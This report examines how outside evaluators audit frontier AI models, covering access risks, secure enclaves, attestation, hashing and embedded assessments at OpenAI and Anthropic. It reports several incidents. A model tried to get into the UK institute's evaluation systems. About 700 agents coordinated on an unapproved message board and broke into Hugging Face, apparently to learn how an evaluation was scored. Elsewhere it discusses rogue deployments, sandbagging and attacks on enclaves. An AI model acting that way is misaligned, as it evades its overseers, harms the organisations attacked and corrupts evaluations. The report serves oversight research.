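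Output probabilities can reveal part of a model's design. Charnock and colleagues cite research that used them to work out the width of a model's hidden layers. In its last step, a language model might turn 4,096 internal numbers into a score for each of 100,000 tokens. It multiplies each internal number by its own fixed pattern of scores, then adds up the results. Every list of scores is therefore a combination of the same 4,096 patterns, so at most 4,096 lists can be independent, however many prompts an outsider tries. The outsider can find the width by collecting lists until new ones are all combinations of earlier ones, then counting the independent ones. A developer can make this harder by rounding the scores or returning only the highest few, but an honest auditor then gets less information too.

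Helpful-only models, which don't refuse harmful requests, pose a different kind of risk because a malicious evaluator, or anyone who stole an evaluator's password, could use one to plan a cyberattack. Evaluators who test safeguards also learn how to get around them.

Evaluators may also carry knowledge between competitors unintentionally. METR, for example, has studied internal models at four rival companies, and its staff still know what they learned at one company when they visit the next. Software can't prevent this, so companies have to rely on confidentiality agreements and on evaluators assigning different people to different clients.

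### The Access-Risk Matrix

Hurel and colleagues wrote their report for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank. They held three online workshops between October and December 2025 and consulted 39 experts in all, including AI developers, evaluators and cybersecurity specialists. This work produced the Access-Risk Matrix, which rates how much each kind of access would help with each kind of harm. A high rating means an attack would be much harder without that access. A medium rating means the access helps but isn't the main means of attack, and a low rating means it contributes only indirectly.

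The table shows most of the matrix. The full version also covers stolen passwords, accounts that stay open too long and harmful use of the model. A dash means the matrix has no rating.

| Access to | Theft of the model | Copying the developer's methods | Altering the model | Getting round safeguards | Accidental exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs | Medium | Low | – | High | Low |
| Internals, to read | High | Medium | – | Medium | High |
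| Internals, to change | Medium | – | High | High | Medium |
| Settings, such as system prompts | – | – | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Training data | – | High | Medium | Low | High |
| Evaluation data and results | – | Medium | Low | Medium | High |
| Tools and scaffold | – | – | – | Medium | – |
| Computing infrastructure | Medium | Low | Medium | Low | Medium |

These ratings are expert judgements, not measured frequencies. Hurel and colleagues call them indicative and acknowledge that some of the threats are hypothetical and that companies disclose few incidents. Most of their real-world examples don't involve evaluators. Google supported the project. The matrix doesn't cover access for government regulators.

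The matrix puts activations and weights in the same row, which is a bigger problem for anyone planning an audit. An auditor who downloads the weights can take a copy of the model, but one who reads a single layer's activations through an interface can't. The risk of theft therefore depends more on how the auditor gets access than on which row of the matrix the access falls in.

Hurel and colleagues consider permission to change a model's internals the riskiest kind of access. It includes fine-tuning, the method that most helped AISI's blue team find hidden abilities. Developers can grant it at less risk than the table suggests, because altering a model harms other people only if they use the altered version. The developer can let the auditor train a separate copy on the developer's own servers and delete it afterwards. Until then, the copy may be more dangerous than the original, so the developer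 still has to guard it.

### A research interface

Under structured access, an auditor uses tools such as fine-tuning through an interface while the weights stay on the developer's servers. A limit on how much data can leave those servers protects the weights well. A model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes. If the interface let out 10 megabytes a day, an auditor who used the entire limit to smuggle out weights would need 200,000 days, or almost 550 years, to copy the model.

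The same limit would hamper honest auditors. If a layer produces 10,000 numbers for each token, at two bytes each, 10 megabytes holds its activations for only 500 tokens, so the auditor would have to train probes on the developer's servers and take away only the results. The limit also does little to prevent distillation, because 10 megabytes can hold about 2.5 million tokens of text.

The developer's main worry is misuse, which it can reduce by recording every request and closing accounts automatically. The auditor has to trust the developer a great deal, because the developer sees every question and could train on it or answer from a different model.

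This arrangement needs no new science, since companies already offer fine-tuning and output probabilities through ordinary interfaces, though seldom for their strongest models. The main demand is on staff time. Charnock and colleagues warn that a company may have few people experienced with the necessary safeguards, and that those people may be busy.

### A guarded room

Some material is too sensitive for remote access, so auditors have to inspect it on site. Charnock and colleagues list precautions that other industries use for such visits, including reading rooms, escorts, background checks and temporary accounts limited to the permissions a visitor needs. A company can also ban outside devices from its wireless network.

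Auditors working on site can read training records, question staff and run tests on the developer's computers. On-site access suits claims about process, which depend on documents and people as well as the model. The developer has to trust the auditors not to pass on what they learn.

The auditor still has to trust the developer's computers. An auditor on site can ask to watch an employee load the checkpoint that customers use, which a remote auditor cannot do, but a determined developer could stage this. The developer could also record the test questions.

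On-site evaluation is evidently feasible for a few evaluators at a time. In 2025 Tlaie and Farrell called it the preferred format but "currently unfeasible". Since then, METR has spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic, and Apollo Research has sent a team to OpenAI. Visits like these take months of skilled work, so they are hard to repeat for every model.

The developer could instead send the weights to the evaluator's premises. The evaluator would no longer have to reveal its questions, but it would have to keep the weights secure. UK AISI announced in October 2026 that it had made security changes to its tests of frontier models, and that some work remained. Few evaluators have a government's resources for security.

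### How a secure enclave works

A secure enclave is meant to let two parties use a computer that neither fully trusts. Google Research's *Private analytics via zero-trust aggregation* describes it as a protected part of the processor and memory, isolated from the rest of the device. Software inside can work on decrypted data while the machine's operator sees only encrypted data.

According to *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026), the protection relies on two keys. The chip derives a private key from secret numbers that the manufacturer burns into it, and uses this key to sign statements. The manufacturer publishes certificates that let anyone check that a signature came from a genuine chip. A separate, temporary key encrypts everything the enclave holds in memory.

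In attestation, the chip signs a statement identifying exactly which software it has loaded. This makes an enclave useful for audits, because encryption alone wouldn't show whether the software inside was running the agreed test or copying the questions to the developer.

The protocol below combines steps from Trask and colleagues with steps from *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025). Suppose an auditor has 200 secret questions and the developer doesn't want to hand over the weights.

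1. The developer publishes a hash of the weights. Nobody can reconstruct the weights from this fingerprint.
2. The two sides agree on the software that will run the test and on what may leave the enclave, in this case only the number of correct answers. The software's code is public, so each side can build it and calculate the hash it should have.
3. One side rents a machine and starts the enclave. The chip hashes each layer of software as it loads, and the enclave creates a new pair of encryption keys.
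4. The auditor sends the enclave a random number. The chip signs a report that contains this number, the software hashes and the enclave's public key.
5. The auditor checks that the signature comes from a genuine chip, that the hashes match the agreed software and that the random number is the one just sent. The last check prevents someone from replaying an old report. The developer sends its own random number and makes the same checks.
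6. The developer encrypts the weights so that only the enclave can read them, and the auditor does the same with the questions.
7. The enclave hashes the weights it has received. If the result differs from the published hash, it stops.
8. The model answers the questions, and the grading software counts 150 correct answers. The enclave publishes a signed statement that links the hash of the weights, the hash of the test and the score of 150 out of 200.
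9. The enclave shuts down, and the key to its memory disappears.

The side that rents the machine can switch it off but has no other special power. Even if the auditor's test software were malicious, it could not use the score to steal the model. A score from 0 to 200 carries less than 8 bits of information, while a model with a trillion weights takes up 16 trillion bits.

The auditor supplies the questions each time and so knows how often the developer has taken the test. A developer couldn't try 27 model variants on these questions and report only the best.

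Auditors need transcripts, not just a score, to find copied answers, broken tools and refusals. But transcripts have much more room than a score for hiding stolen data. The two sides could let the auditor take away a random sample of transcripts, or run the log-reading software inside the enclave and release only its findings.

Another complication is that both sides may have code they want to keep secret. The developer may not want to reveal how it runs its model, and the auditor may not want to reveal how it grades the answers, but neither should let code it can't read handle its secrets. Trask and colleagues address this by letting each side hide parts of its code. A program then checks that the hidden parts use only functions from an approved list, none of which can send data out of the enclave. For example, a hidden line may multiply two matrices but can't open a network connection.

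### What the pilots have tested

OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software, ran an early trial with Anthropic and the UK institute in 2024. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes a test of GPT-2 on five rows of a biology dataset. Both the model and the dataset were public stand-ins for the secret ones the two organisations might use later. The trial took just over 28 minutes with everyone on the same call. Moving the data, running the test and returning the result took 71 seconds, and people spent the rest of the time agreeing on what the enclave should do.

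The 2026 pilots used model weights and test questions that were actually secret. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) reported in August that outsiders had tested a Google DeepMind model without seeing its weights or showing Google their questions. The model was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which is small and had already been released. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit, used prompts that no model had previously processed, from a reserve kept by the industry group MLCommons. Singapore's AI safety institute ran a separate test with its own prompts.

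AVERI's prompts asked for help with tasks such as weapons and cyberattacks, and its staff graded the answers. The pilot therefore tested how the model responds to harmful requests rather than the limits of its ability, but the same equipment could run a capability test.

Trask and colleagues acknowledge gaps in the protection. AVERI knew and accepted that it couldn't check all the code, because Google's software for running the model used proprietary functions that would have taken too much work to replace. Outsiders also couldn't rebuild the enclave's operating system and get an identical copy, and Google's own services signed and verified the attestation report.

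Google owned the model, the data centre and the service that verified the enclave, so AVERI had to rely on Google for much of the protection that was meant to hide its questions from Google. This still protected the questions better than an ordinary interface, where Google would receive them as plain text. An independent cloud company would give the evaluator a stronger guarantee, but Google would then have to put its weights on that company's computers.

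The prototype by Schnabl and colleagues shows how much enclaves can reduce performance on unsuitable hardware. The team ran the 8-billion-weight version of Llama 3.1 in an Amazon enclave that couldn't use graphics chips (GPUs), which do most AI computing. They had to compress the model to fit it into memory. The last column of the table gives the model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

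| Set-up | Tokens per second | Cost per 100,000 tokens | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enclave, ordinary processors, compressed model | 1.84 | $5.80 | 51.4% |
| No enclave, ordinary processors, compressed model | 2.04 | $2.61 | 52.6% |
| No enclave, GPU, full model | 202 | $0.12 | 58.9% |

The enclave cost about 48 times as much as the GPU. The paper's headline figure of 21.7 compares ordinary processors with the GPU and leaves out the cost of the enclave. But most of the expense came from running without a GPU, which newer chips make unnecessary. Nvidia's H100, which both OpenMined trials used, can run as part of an enclave, and Nvidia reports a slowdown of less than 5%.

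Model size is now a bigger technical obstacle than speed. The Google pilot used a single H100 chip with 80 gigabytes of memory. A two-terabyte model would need at least 25 such chips, and the timing of messages between them could leak information about the model's design. Trask and colleagues plan to try larger clusters next, but they consider legal agreements and code review the main bottleneck.

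Funders and governments are supporting further work. Longterm Wiki's *OpenMined Foundation — Secure Enclaves for LLM Evaluation* records a two-year, $10.9 million grant from the foundation Open Philanthropy. CAISI plans to use OpenMined's software for tests that protect both developers' models and other organisations' data. Tinfoil (2026), a company that hosts enclaves, is working with the Brussels think tank Pour Demain on a design that would let auditors record and alter activations inside an enclave, while restricting what they can take away. This would combine an enclave's protection with some of the tools of a research interface.

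### Is the tested model the one people use?

A signed score is of little use to customers if the developer tests one model and sells another. Schnabl and colleagues use the hash of the weights to check that the two models are the same. When the developer puts the model into service, it loads the weights into another enclave, which calculates their hash and looks up the signed audit result. If the hashes differ, the enclave does not run. If they match, each customer can receive a signed statement that links the model, the prompt, the answer and the audit score.

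Suppose a developer wants its model to look harmless, so it publishes the hash of a weaker model and submits that one for testing. The audit will go smoothly because the weights match the published hash. The deception is detected only when the developer loads the stronger model into the second enclave and its hash doesn't match. If the developer serves customers from ordinary computers, nothing forces this check, and customers have to trust the company's claim that it deployed the model with the published hash.

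The check also catches honest mistakes, such as an employee loading the wrong version. But it covers only what the hash covers.

| What the developer does after the audit | Does the second enclave object? |
|---|---|
| Deploys a different model | Yes |
| Fine-tunes the model slightly | Yes |
| Compresses the model to save money | Yes, unless an enclave has certified the compression |
| Gives the same model better tools | No, unless the hash also covers the scaffold |
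| Removes a safety filter outside the model | No, unless the hash also covers the filter |

A hash doesn't show whether an update is harmless or dangerous, so a developer that changes its models every week would need frequent new audits. Schnabl and colleagues offer a way to avoid this when the change is compression. An enclave compresses the full model and signs a statement linking the hashes of the original and compressed models. This proves where the compressed model came from, but not that it performs equally well. In their prototype, the compressed model scored 7.5 points lower on MMLU than the full one, partly because of the compression.

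Serving every customer from enclaves would be a large change for most developers. An auditor could more easily send occasional prompts to the public service and run the same prompts on the audited model in an enclave. Small differences between the responses would be normal because hardware varies and models' word selection is partly random. With enough prompts, the auditor could detect a very different model, but probably not a slightly altered one.

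### Fingerprints for logs

Hashes can protect evaluation logs as well as weights. The software calculates a hash for the first entry, then includes that hash when it calculates the next one:

hash 2 = H(hash 1, entry 2), hash 3 = H(hash 2, entry 3), and so on.

If the developer publishes the last hash on the day of the test and later deletes entry 40, every hash from the fortieth onwards changes, so the last one no longer matches the published hash. The auditor needs the full log to check this, but the developer can keep the log secret until then.

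Short entries need extra protection. If a developer publishes only the hash of a score out of 100, anyone can hash all 101 possible scores and see which one matches. The developer can prevent this by adding a long random string to the score before hashing it, then revealing the string along with the score.

The chain can't stop a developer from inventing an entire run before hashing it. An enclave can do better by running the test itself and signing the log, as long as its software records everything.

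### Attacks on enclaves

Trask and colleagues write that breaking an enclave would take collusion between the company that runs the computer and the chipmaker. Enclaves are meant to work this way, but researchers have repeatedly found ways round the protection. Schnabl and colleagues cite attacks that infer secrets from patterns in encrypted memory, disturb the protected software with malicious interrupts or confuse the processor about where its data are stored. Several of these attacks require the attacker to control the machine, as a cloud company does.

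Manufacturers can fix some of these flaws with updates. The attestation report includes the version of the chip's basic software, so an auditor can reject a machine that lacks a known fix. But this check doesn't catch undiscovered flaws, and the auditor can't inspect the software for them because manufacturers keep it secret. If a chip's secret numbers leaked, an attacker could forge its attestations.

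Mistakes in the software around an enclave can be just as serious. Meta uses enclaves to let AI summarise WhatsApp messages without Meta being able to read them. *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026), by the security firm Trail of Bits, reports that the audit found several vulnerabilities that compromised this privacy. Some problems of this kind arise when an enclave loads data that the attestation doesn't cover. Meta fixed the vulnerabilities before launch, which is a good argument for having outsiders examine an enclave before trusting it with valuable weights.

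Running the same audit on chips from several manufacturers would make a false result less likely but a leak more likely. Suppose three kinds of enclave each have an independent 5% chance of being broken. An attacker would have to break all three to fake matching results, and the chance of that is 0.05³, or 1 in 8,000. Breaking any one would be enough to steal the weights, and the chance of that is 1 − 0.95³, or about 14%. A developer worried about theft would therefore choose a single kind of enclave, while an auditor worried about faked results would prefer three.

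The model being tested could also be the attacker. In a UK AISI test described earlier, a model tried to get into the institute's evaluation systems. Trask and colleagues speculate that if a model altered its weights or the software around it, the hash would no longer match and the enclave would stop at once. A single attestation would not be enough for this, because it describes the software at the moment it loads. They also warn that an administrator who could log in might change the code after the chip had signed the attestation. To catch a model doing the same, the enclave would have to keep measuring its software during the test.

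### Proofs that need no trusted chip

A developer that has committed to its weights could also use a zero-knowledge proof, described earlier, to prove a test score without revealing the weights. The auditor can check the proof on any computer. Both sides have to trust the mathematics and the software that implements it, but not a chip maker or a cloud company.

These proofs still take far too long for most audits. Bicakci (2026), in *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model*, judges that they require too much computation to be practical for models with tens of billions of weights. The zkLLMPoT system described earlier needed 131 seconds to prove the main operations for 512 tokens on a model with 13 billion weights. If the time grew only in proportion to the text, proving a test of 500 passages of that length would take about 18 hours, and proving a single agent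 run of 2 million tokens would take almost six days. A model with a trillion weights would take much longer.

Zero-knowledge proofs also don't hide the auditor's questions from the developer, which has to run the model on them. The developer could train on the questions afterwards, so they are good for only one test. Other cryptographic methods can compute on encrypted questions without decrypting them, but Bicakci considers those impractical for language models by several orders of magnitude. Enclaves are currently the only way to hide both a sizeable model from the auditor and the test from the developer, although they rely on hardware that researchers have broken before.

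### What a valid signature can't tell an auditor

Bicakci stresses that attestation can certify which model and software processed an input, but not whether the output was any good. A bad test run inside an enclave therefore still gives a misleading score, even though the certificate is genuine. If OpenAI had run SWE-bench Verified in an enclave, the chip would have signed results from the same faulty tasks.

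The signature is equally valid if the model sandbags or the auditor uses a poor scaffold. An enclave can make these problems easier to investigate by letting the auditor fine-tune the model without taking a copy. The developer has to agree to the fine-tuning in advance, and the auditor has to know what to train the model on.

A hash also can't show that the developer submitted its strongest model. A company could publish the hash of the model it sells, pass every check and keep a more capable one for its own staff. An auditor trying to detect this would need computing records, internal documents or people at the company who are free to answer questions.

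## What access have outside evaluators had so far?

Before 2026, outside evaluators seldom saw a developer's computing records or internal documents. They usually tested a checkpoint through an interface shortly before the company released it. Since March 2026, a few evaluators have worked inside Anthropic and OpenAI, and the chief executives of both companies have promised to admit more. The terms OpenAI has offered so far are much narrower than what its chief executive promised. Most of the evaluators' work inside the companies concerns how models behave and how well developers monitor them, rather than what the models can do.

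### Tests before release

METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 evaluations of model capabilities from March 2023 to September 2026. METR worked with the developer on 12 of them. The other three covered DeepSeek's models and Alibaba's Qwen, whose weights are public, so METR could test them without the developers' help.

Outsiders who test a closed model before its release often have little time. In 2025 outside testers had under a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5, and METR later had ten working days to test Claude Mythos 5.1. Epoch AI's test on the Erdős problems allowed each attempt up to 72 hours. An evaluator with five days could complete one round of such a test, but couldn't then read the logs, fix a faulty tool and run it all again. A rushed tester may still find that a model can do something, but if the model fails, the tester may not have time to check whether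 the set-up was to blame.

According to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), testers of GPT-5 received early checkpoints, some of OpenAI's own results and, where necessary, a guarantee that OpenAI would not keep their queries. Organisations testing hacking and biology skills had versions of the model with and without safeguards. Several others could read the model's raw written reasoning, which may reveal sandbagging. OpenAI doesn't mention giving any testers training data or permission to fine-tune GPT-5.

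Before OpenAI released the weights of its gpt-oss models, it fine-tuned them to find out whether a malicious user could make them dangerous in areas such as biology and hacking. Outsiders spent several weeks reviewing the methods and results, and OpenAI changed the final procedure in response. The reviewers could criticise the design, but they had to rely on OpenAI's runs. OpenAI says few organisations outside the big AI companies have the equipment for such experiments. Once the weights were public, anyone with enough computing power could try to run them.

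OpenAI also published excerpts from its contracts with testers, who needed the company's written approval before publishing anything. OpenAI's confidential information included the outputs of any model version still unreleased on the planned publication date, and whatever testers had discovered by using it. If a tester found a dangerous ability in a June checkpoint and OpenAI released a different checkpoint in August, the finding would remain confidential because the June checkpoint was still unreleased.

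The terms of the contract were also confidential, so an evaluator needed permission even to tell readers what it wasn't allowed to say. OpenAI says it reviews publications to protect confidential information and correct factual errors. It has approved detailed reports by METR, Apollo Research and the security company Irregular, but readers can't know whether it rejected others.

### METR's report on four companies

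METR obtained better terms for a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), published in May, covers 16 February to 16 March. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw reasoning. The companies also shared non-public information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored them, and how fast they were improving.

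METR examined whether AI agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that they could plausibly start a small one but could not make it very hard to shut down.

Much of the evidence for this was about what agents could do. According to METR's summary for its supporters, the team used six benchmarks and eight open-ended challenges, including hacking METR's own infrastructure. When progress was easy to check, agents could complete software projects that would take experts days or weeks. They were much weaker at strategic judgement and stealth.

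METR also claimed that the agents could not hide a large rogue deployment from a company that was actively looking for one. It says the depth of its access and the breadth of its analysis let it state this without the caveats that earlier projects needed. This is good evidence that inside access can strengthen a claim about what models can't do, although METR's claim also depends on the companies' safeguards.

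METR first wrote a private report for each company, and each company then decided which of its non-public information METR could disclose. The companies received a draft of the public report a week before publication, and METR made minor edits in response to their comments, but the companies had no right to approve the report.

The arrangement had some large gaps. Any company could have withdrawn without explanation before approving the use of its information, so readers can't tell whether a fifth company took part besides the four named. Companies could also remove or anonymise anything non-public about themselves. METR noted these changes only where it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions, and it acknowledges that some interesting supporting details were removed without a note.

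### Inside the offices

Meanwhile, METR had sent a staff member to Anthropic for three weeks in March. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the research organisation GovAI, calls this the first embedded assessment of a leading AI developer's internal systems. The METR researcher tested some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents and found several weaknesses the company hadn't known about. An Anthropic employee had started the project separately from the four-company pilot, but METR included some of the findings in the May report.

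The next visit followed the break-in at Hugging Face. Two METR researchers and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent a total of six days at OpenAI investigating seven agreed questions. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which Redwood Research also published, covers events from 26 June to 13 July. The investigators found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on a message board that OpenAI hadn't approved, and that about 700 had joined the attack. The agents' main motive seemed to be learning how the evaluation was scored.

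The three investigators had at most 18 working days on site between them to study 1,200 agents. Charnock and colleagues note that the investigators had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable.

The investigators also couldn't query the main model or get direct access to the relevant infrastructure data. This made it harder to test their explanation of the motive, which they had to infer from the records. With access to the model, they could have told fresh copies exactly how the evaluation was scored and checked whether those copies still tried to break in.

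METR states that OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions apart from the redactions the report mentions. A LessWrong commenter on *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* nonetheless criticised OpenAI for taking credit for an independent investigation while setting "extremely restrictive terms". The commenter wanted investigators to have the kind of access that the US National Transportation Safety Board has when investigating plane crashes.

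METR has asked for more access in future investigations too. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants to search training data with AI classifiers, for example to find out how often similar incidents occurred during training. It also suggests experiments that remove parts of the training data and measure the effect on the model's behaviour.

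METR's website also lists a study called *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*. OpenAI said in November that it had recently worked with METR to stress-test its monitoring.

### The September promises

After the Hugging Face break-in, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company was "unilaterally committing" to embedded evaluators. He considers them key to verifying that developers follow the safety practices they publicly describe. On 12 September OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to give independent evaluators "employee-like access". Charnock and colleagues report that Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft expressed general support for the idea.

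Employees' access varies by job, and an engineer who trains models sees far more than a salesperson. Charnock and colleagues suggest that evaluators should see what the company's own staff see when they do similar risk assessments, or what its senior alignment researchers see. Apollo Research asked for "employee-equivalent access" later that month.

By then, OpenAI had started to set its own terms for outside assessors. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that on 22 September the company published four areas for them to work on and seven principles for them to follow. One principle is that the company should have time to fix problems before assessors publish them. This makes sense for a security flaw that attackers could exploit, but less sense for an inflated test score, because customers would keep relying on the wrong number in the meantime.

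The best-documented outside work at Anthropic since the promises is METR's study of research acceleration. METR began the study a month before Altman's announcement and finished it at the end of October. Amodei had committed the company to an ongoing arrangement, which a single project with an end date doesn't fulfil.

### OpenAI's four pilots

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, announced agreements with four organisations. The table is based on OpenAI's and the evaluators' descriptions of the plans.

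| Evaluator | What it will study | What OpenAI planned to open |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research (six people, four months) | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Selected models and checkpoints, training data, test results, records of changes to training, monitoring systems, some staff |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and probably its monitoring again | Samples of that run's checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records |
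| Transluce (six weeks) | How well OpenAI's own alignment tests detect behaviour such as deception | A handful of models, their raw reasoning, selected tests, past transcripts, safety documents |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Model internals |

The Apollo Research pilot is by far the largest of the arrangements whose staffing is known. Six people worked on it for four months, a total of 24 person-months. METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff at Anthropic for eleven weeks, or a little over six person-months.

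These evaluators can write more freely than the testers of 2025. OpenAI may ask Apollo Research to remove confidential information, including evidence for its conclusions, but may not ask it to remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the missing material affects its conclusions. It calls this right to describe the limits of its own work "meta-transparency".

If OpenAI removes the evidence behind a finding, readers will learn what Apollo concluded and that something is missing, but they won't be able to check the reasoning. They will have to trust Apollo instead of OpenAI, which is an improvement if Apollo is more independent and has seen enough evidence.

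Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a further restriction on evaluators, who can't publish any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Transluce's staff will have access to at least one such model from early December, but the public will hear only about released models, which outsiders can already query. Transluce will give an unredacted report to the Safety and Security Committee, an oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee could act on the report, but outsiders might never find out why.

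Conversations with staff are restricted too. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that Apollo can talk freely only to employees OpenAI approved in advance. If another employee approaches an evaluator, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before they discuss anything substantial.

According to Apollo's announcement, quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Apollo also can't publish what it learns from an employee unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can tell readers so.

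Suppose an employee knows that a team tested ten versions of a model and reported only the best score. Unless OpenAI has approved that employee in advance, they can't tell Apollo without involving the company, and many people would rather keep quiet. If the employee does speak, Apollo still needs OpenAI's confirmation or a record of the other nine tests. Requiring confirmation protects readers from gossip and honest misunderstandings. The approval rule is harder to defend, because it discourages conversations from which an evaluator could learn which records to ask for.

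Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organisations seem able to talk to employees. None can read the company's internal Slack messages. Von Arx thinks talking to employees is important because they can point out what evaluators have missed.

OpenAI replied that embedded assessments have no established standards yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships. Evaluators may ask to speak to other employees and request official statements about what they have learned informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, says the company is giving deep access to some of its researchers' most sensitive tools and models.

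Transluce says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. It can ask for more during the six weeks, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will report what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. The two intend to arrange a fuller assessment in early 2027 but haven't settled the details.

OpenAI fired three employees who worked on safety, and they later said they feared the company was retreating from Altman's promise. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been the technical contact for the investigators of the Hugging Face attack. He called the promise "an awkward overpromise" and said OpenAI now wants to walk it back quietly.

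Mowshowitz praises OpenAI's choice of evaluators and its decision to start the pilots voluntarily. He also points out that OpenAI presented the pilots as fulfilling its commitments under a White House accord and did not mention Altman's promise. He seems right that the pilots don't meet that promise, because an employee who could speak only to approved colleagues, for six weeks, about selected material would not have normal employee access.

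### The dispute over Apollo's scope

In early December, within three weeks of the announcement of Apollo Research's pilot with OpenAI, Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, complained publicly that OpenAI had interpreted the whole assignment as "one part of one model's training". EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that Apollo had already said the original terms fell short of its standards for a credible embedded evaluation.

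OpenAI's head of research, Mark Chen, called the complaint a "mischaracterization of the initial access we were intending on giving Apollo", according to *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026). He was disappointed that Apollo had tried to influence decisions while talks continued.

If Meinke has described the offer correctly, it is narrower than what OpenAI announced. Nightingale reached the same conclusion in a memo. The word "initial" may explain part of the disagreement, because OpenAI's announcement divided the assessment into two stages and the company may mean to start with one piece of training and open more later. But the announcement's list of what Apollo would get in the first stage already included several models and checkpoints, as well as monitoring systems.

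The scope determines which questions Apollo can answer. It planned to assess four claims:

1. Training did not reward models for subverting their developers' control.
2. Demanding tests do not bring out such behaviour.
3. Models have not attempted it while working inside the company.
4. If a model did reason about it, OpenAI could detect the reasoning.

Access to one part of one model's training could provide evidence about the first claim, at least for that part. It would provide almost no evidence about the third, which concerns what models have done in the company's daily work. Nightingale considers the offered access insufficient to assess the claims in Apollo's assignment. Apollo and OpenAI were still in talks in early December, so the final scope may be wider.

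### GovAI's design choices

Charnock and colleagues divide the design of an embedded assessment into seven choices. They don't expect the first pilots to get everything right, but their recommendations set a more precise standard than "employee-like access".

| Choice | What Charnock and colleagues recommend | OpenAI's pilots |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | At least alignment, monitoring of internal agents, and the limits on what those agents can do | Mainly alignment and monitoring |
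| Information | Access equal to that of staff doing similar work, and more on request unless the developer gives a reason | Selected material; OpenAI decides on Transluce's further requests |
| Length | Continuous | Six weeks for Transluce, four months for Apollo |
| Timing | Extra investigations after serious incidents or major changes | Dates agreed with OpenAI |
| Terms | Prior agreement on access, security, independence and legal protection | Prior agreements, but a dispute over Apollo's scope |
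| Publication | A detailed report at least every quarter, with a narrow right to redact | Two reports from Apollo; no results from Transluce on internal-only models |
| Escalation | A senior employee, then the board, and a government body if all else fails | For Transluce, OpenAI executives and a board committee |

The recommendation on length is the most ambitious. An evaluator who is always there can watch how practices change and check whether the developer has fixed a problem. A resident team could have started investigating the Hugging Face attack at once, whereas the actual investigators had to agree on terms and learn their way around OpenAI's systems after the incident, and then had six days.

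Charnock and colleagues also list unannounced visits as an option. A developer that knows the date of a visit can postpone an embarrassing training run or have employees who are critical of it work elsewhere that week. Surprise visits make this harder, as does a permanent on-site team. An evaluator who was present during the work would also have better evidence about process, such as how many attempts preceded a published proof, than one who read the records later.

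Charnock and colleagues propose a rule on redactions that is stricter than OpenAI's terms in one respect. OpenAI can ask Transluce to remove intellectual property and "other non-public information", which could cover almost everything an evaluator learns inside a company. Charnock and colleagues would give the developer only a narrow right to remove sensitive information. The evaluator would keep control of the text and state whether any removal affects the conclusions. The developer would also publish a plan showing which recommendations it accepts.

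To protect trade secrets, Charnock and colleagues suggest supervising evaluators, keeping them away from unrelated work and making them wait before they can join a competitor. Supervision would reassure the company, but an employee may be less frank about a suspicious test score if a manager's colleague is in the room. Companies could supervise access to code and documents more closely than interviews.

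Charnock and colleagues cite on-site examination in nuclear power, banking and meat production as precedents for permanent inspection. The law gives inspectors access in those industries, but AI evaluators have mostly depended on an invitation.

### Depending on the company's goodwill

Evaluators who need a company's invitation have a reason not to offend it. METR is unusually open about this, writing that its work relies on strong relationships with companies and that this affected the design of the four-company pilot. For example, it let companies leave silently and set a fairly high bar for objecting to redactions.

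METR also left out some unflattering claims that it considered neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, which may just be good editing. Readers lost more because METR tried not to invite striking comparisons between the companies. It had tested unreleased models from four rivals in the same month, so it was unusually well placed to check whose models were ahead. METR stands by its conclusions, but needing all four companies to keep cooperating made it awkward to discuss how their models compared.

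Refusing payment makes evaluators only partly independent of the companies they assess. METR accepts no money for its assessments, though companies give it access and free tokens. Transluce is doing its pilot unpaid, with OpenAI covering the cost of computing. Both could end a bad arrangement without losing a fee, but they would lose access they can't get elsewhere. One reader of METR's May report commented that the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation.

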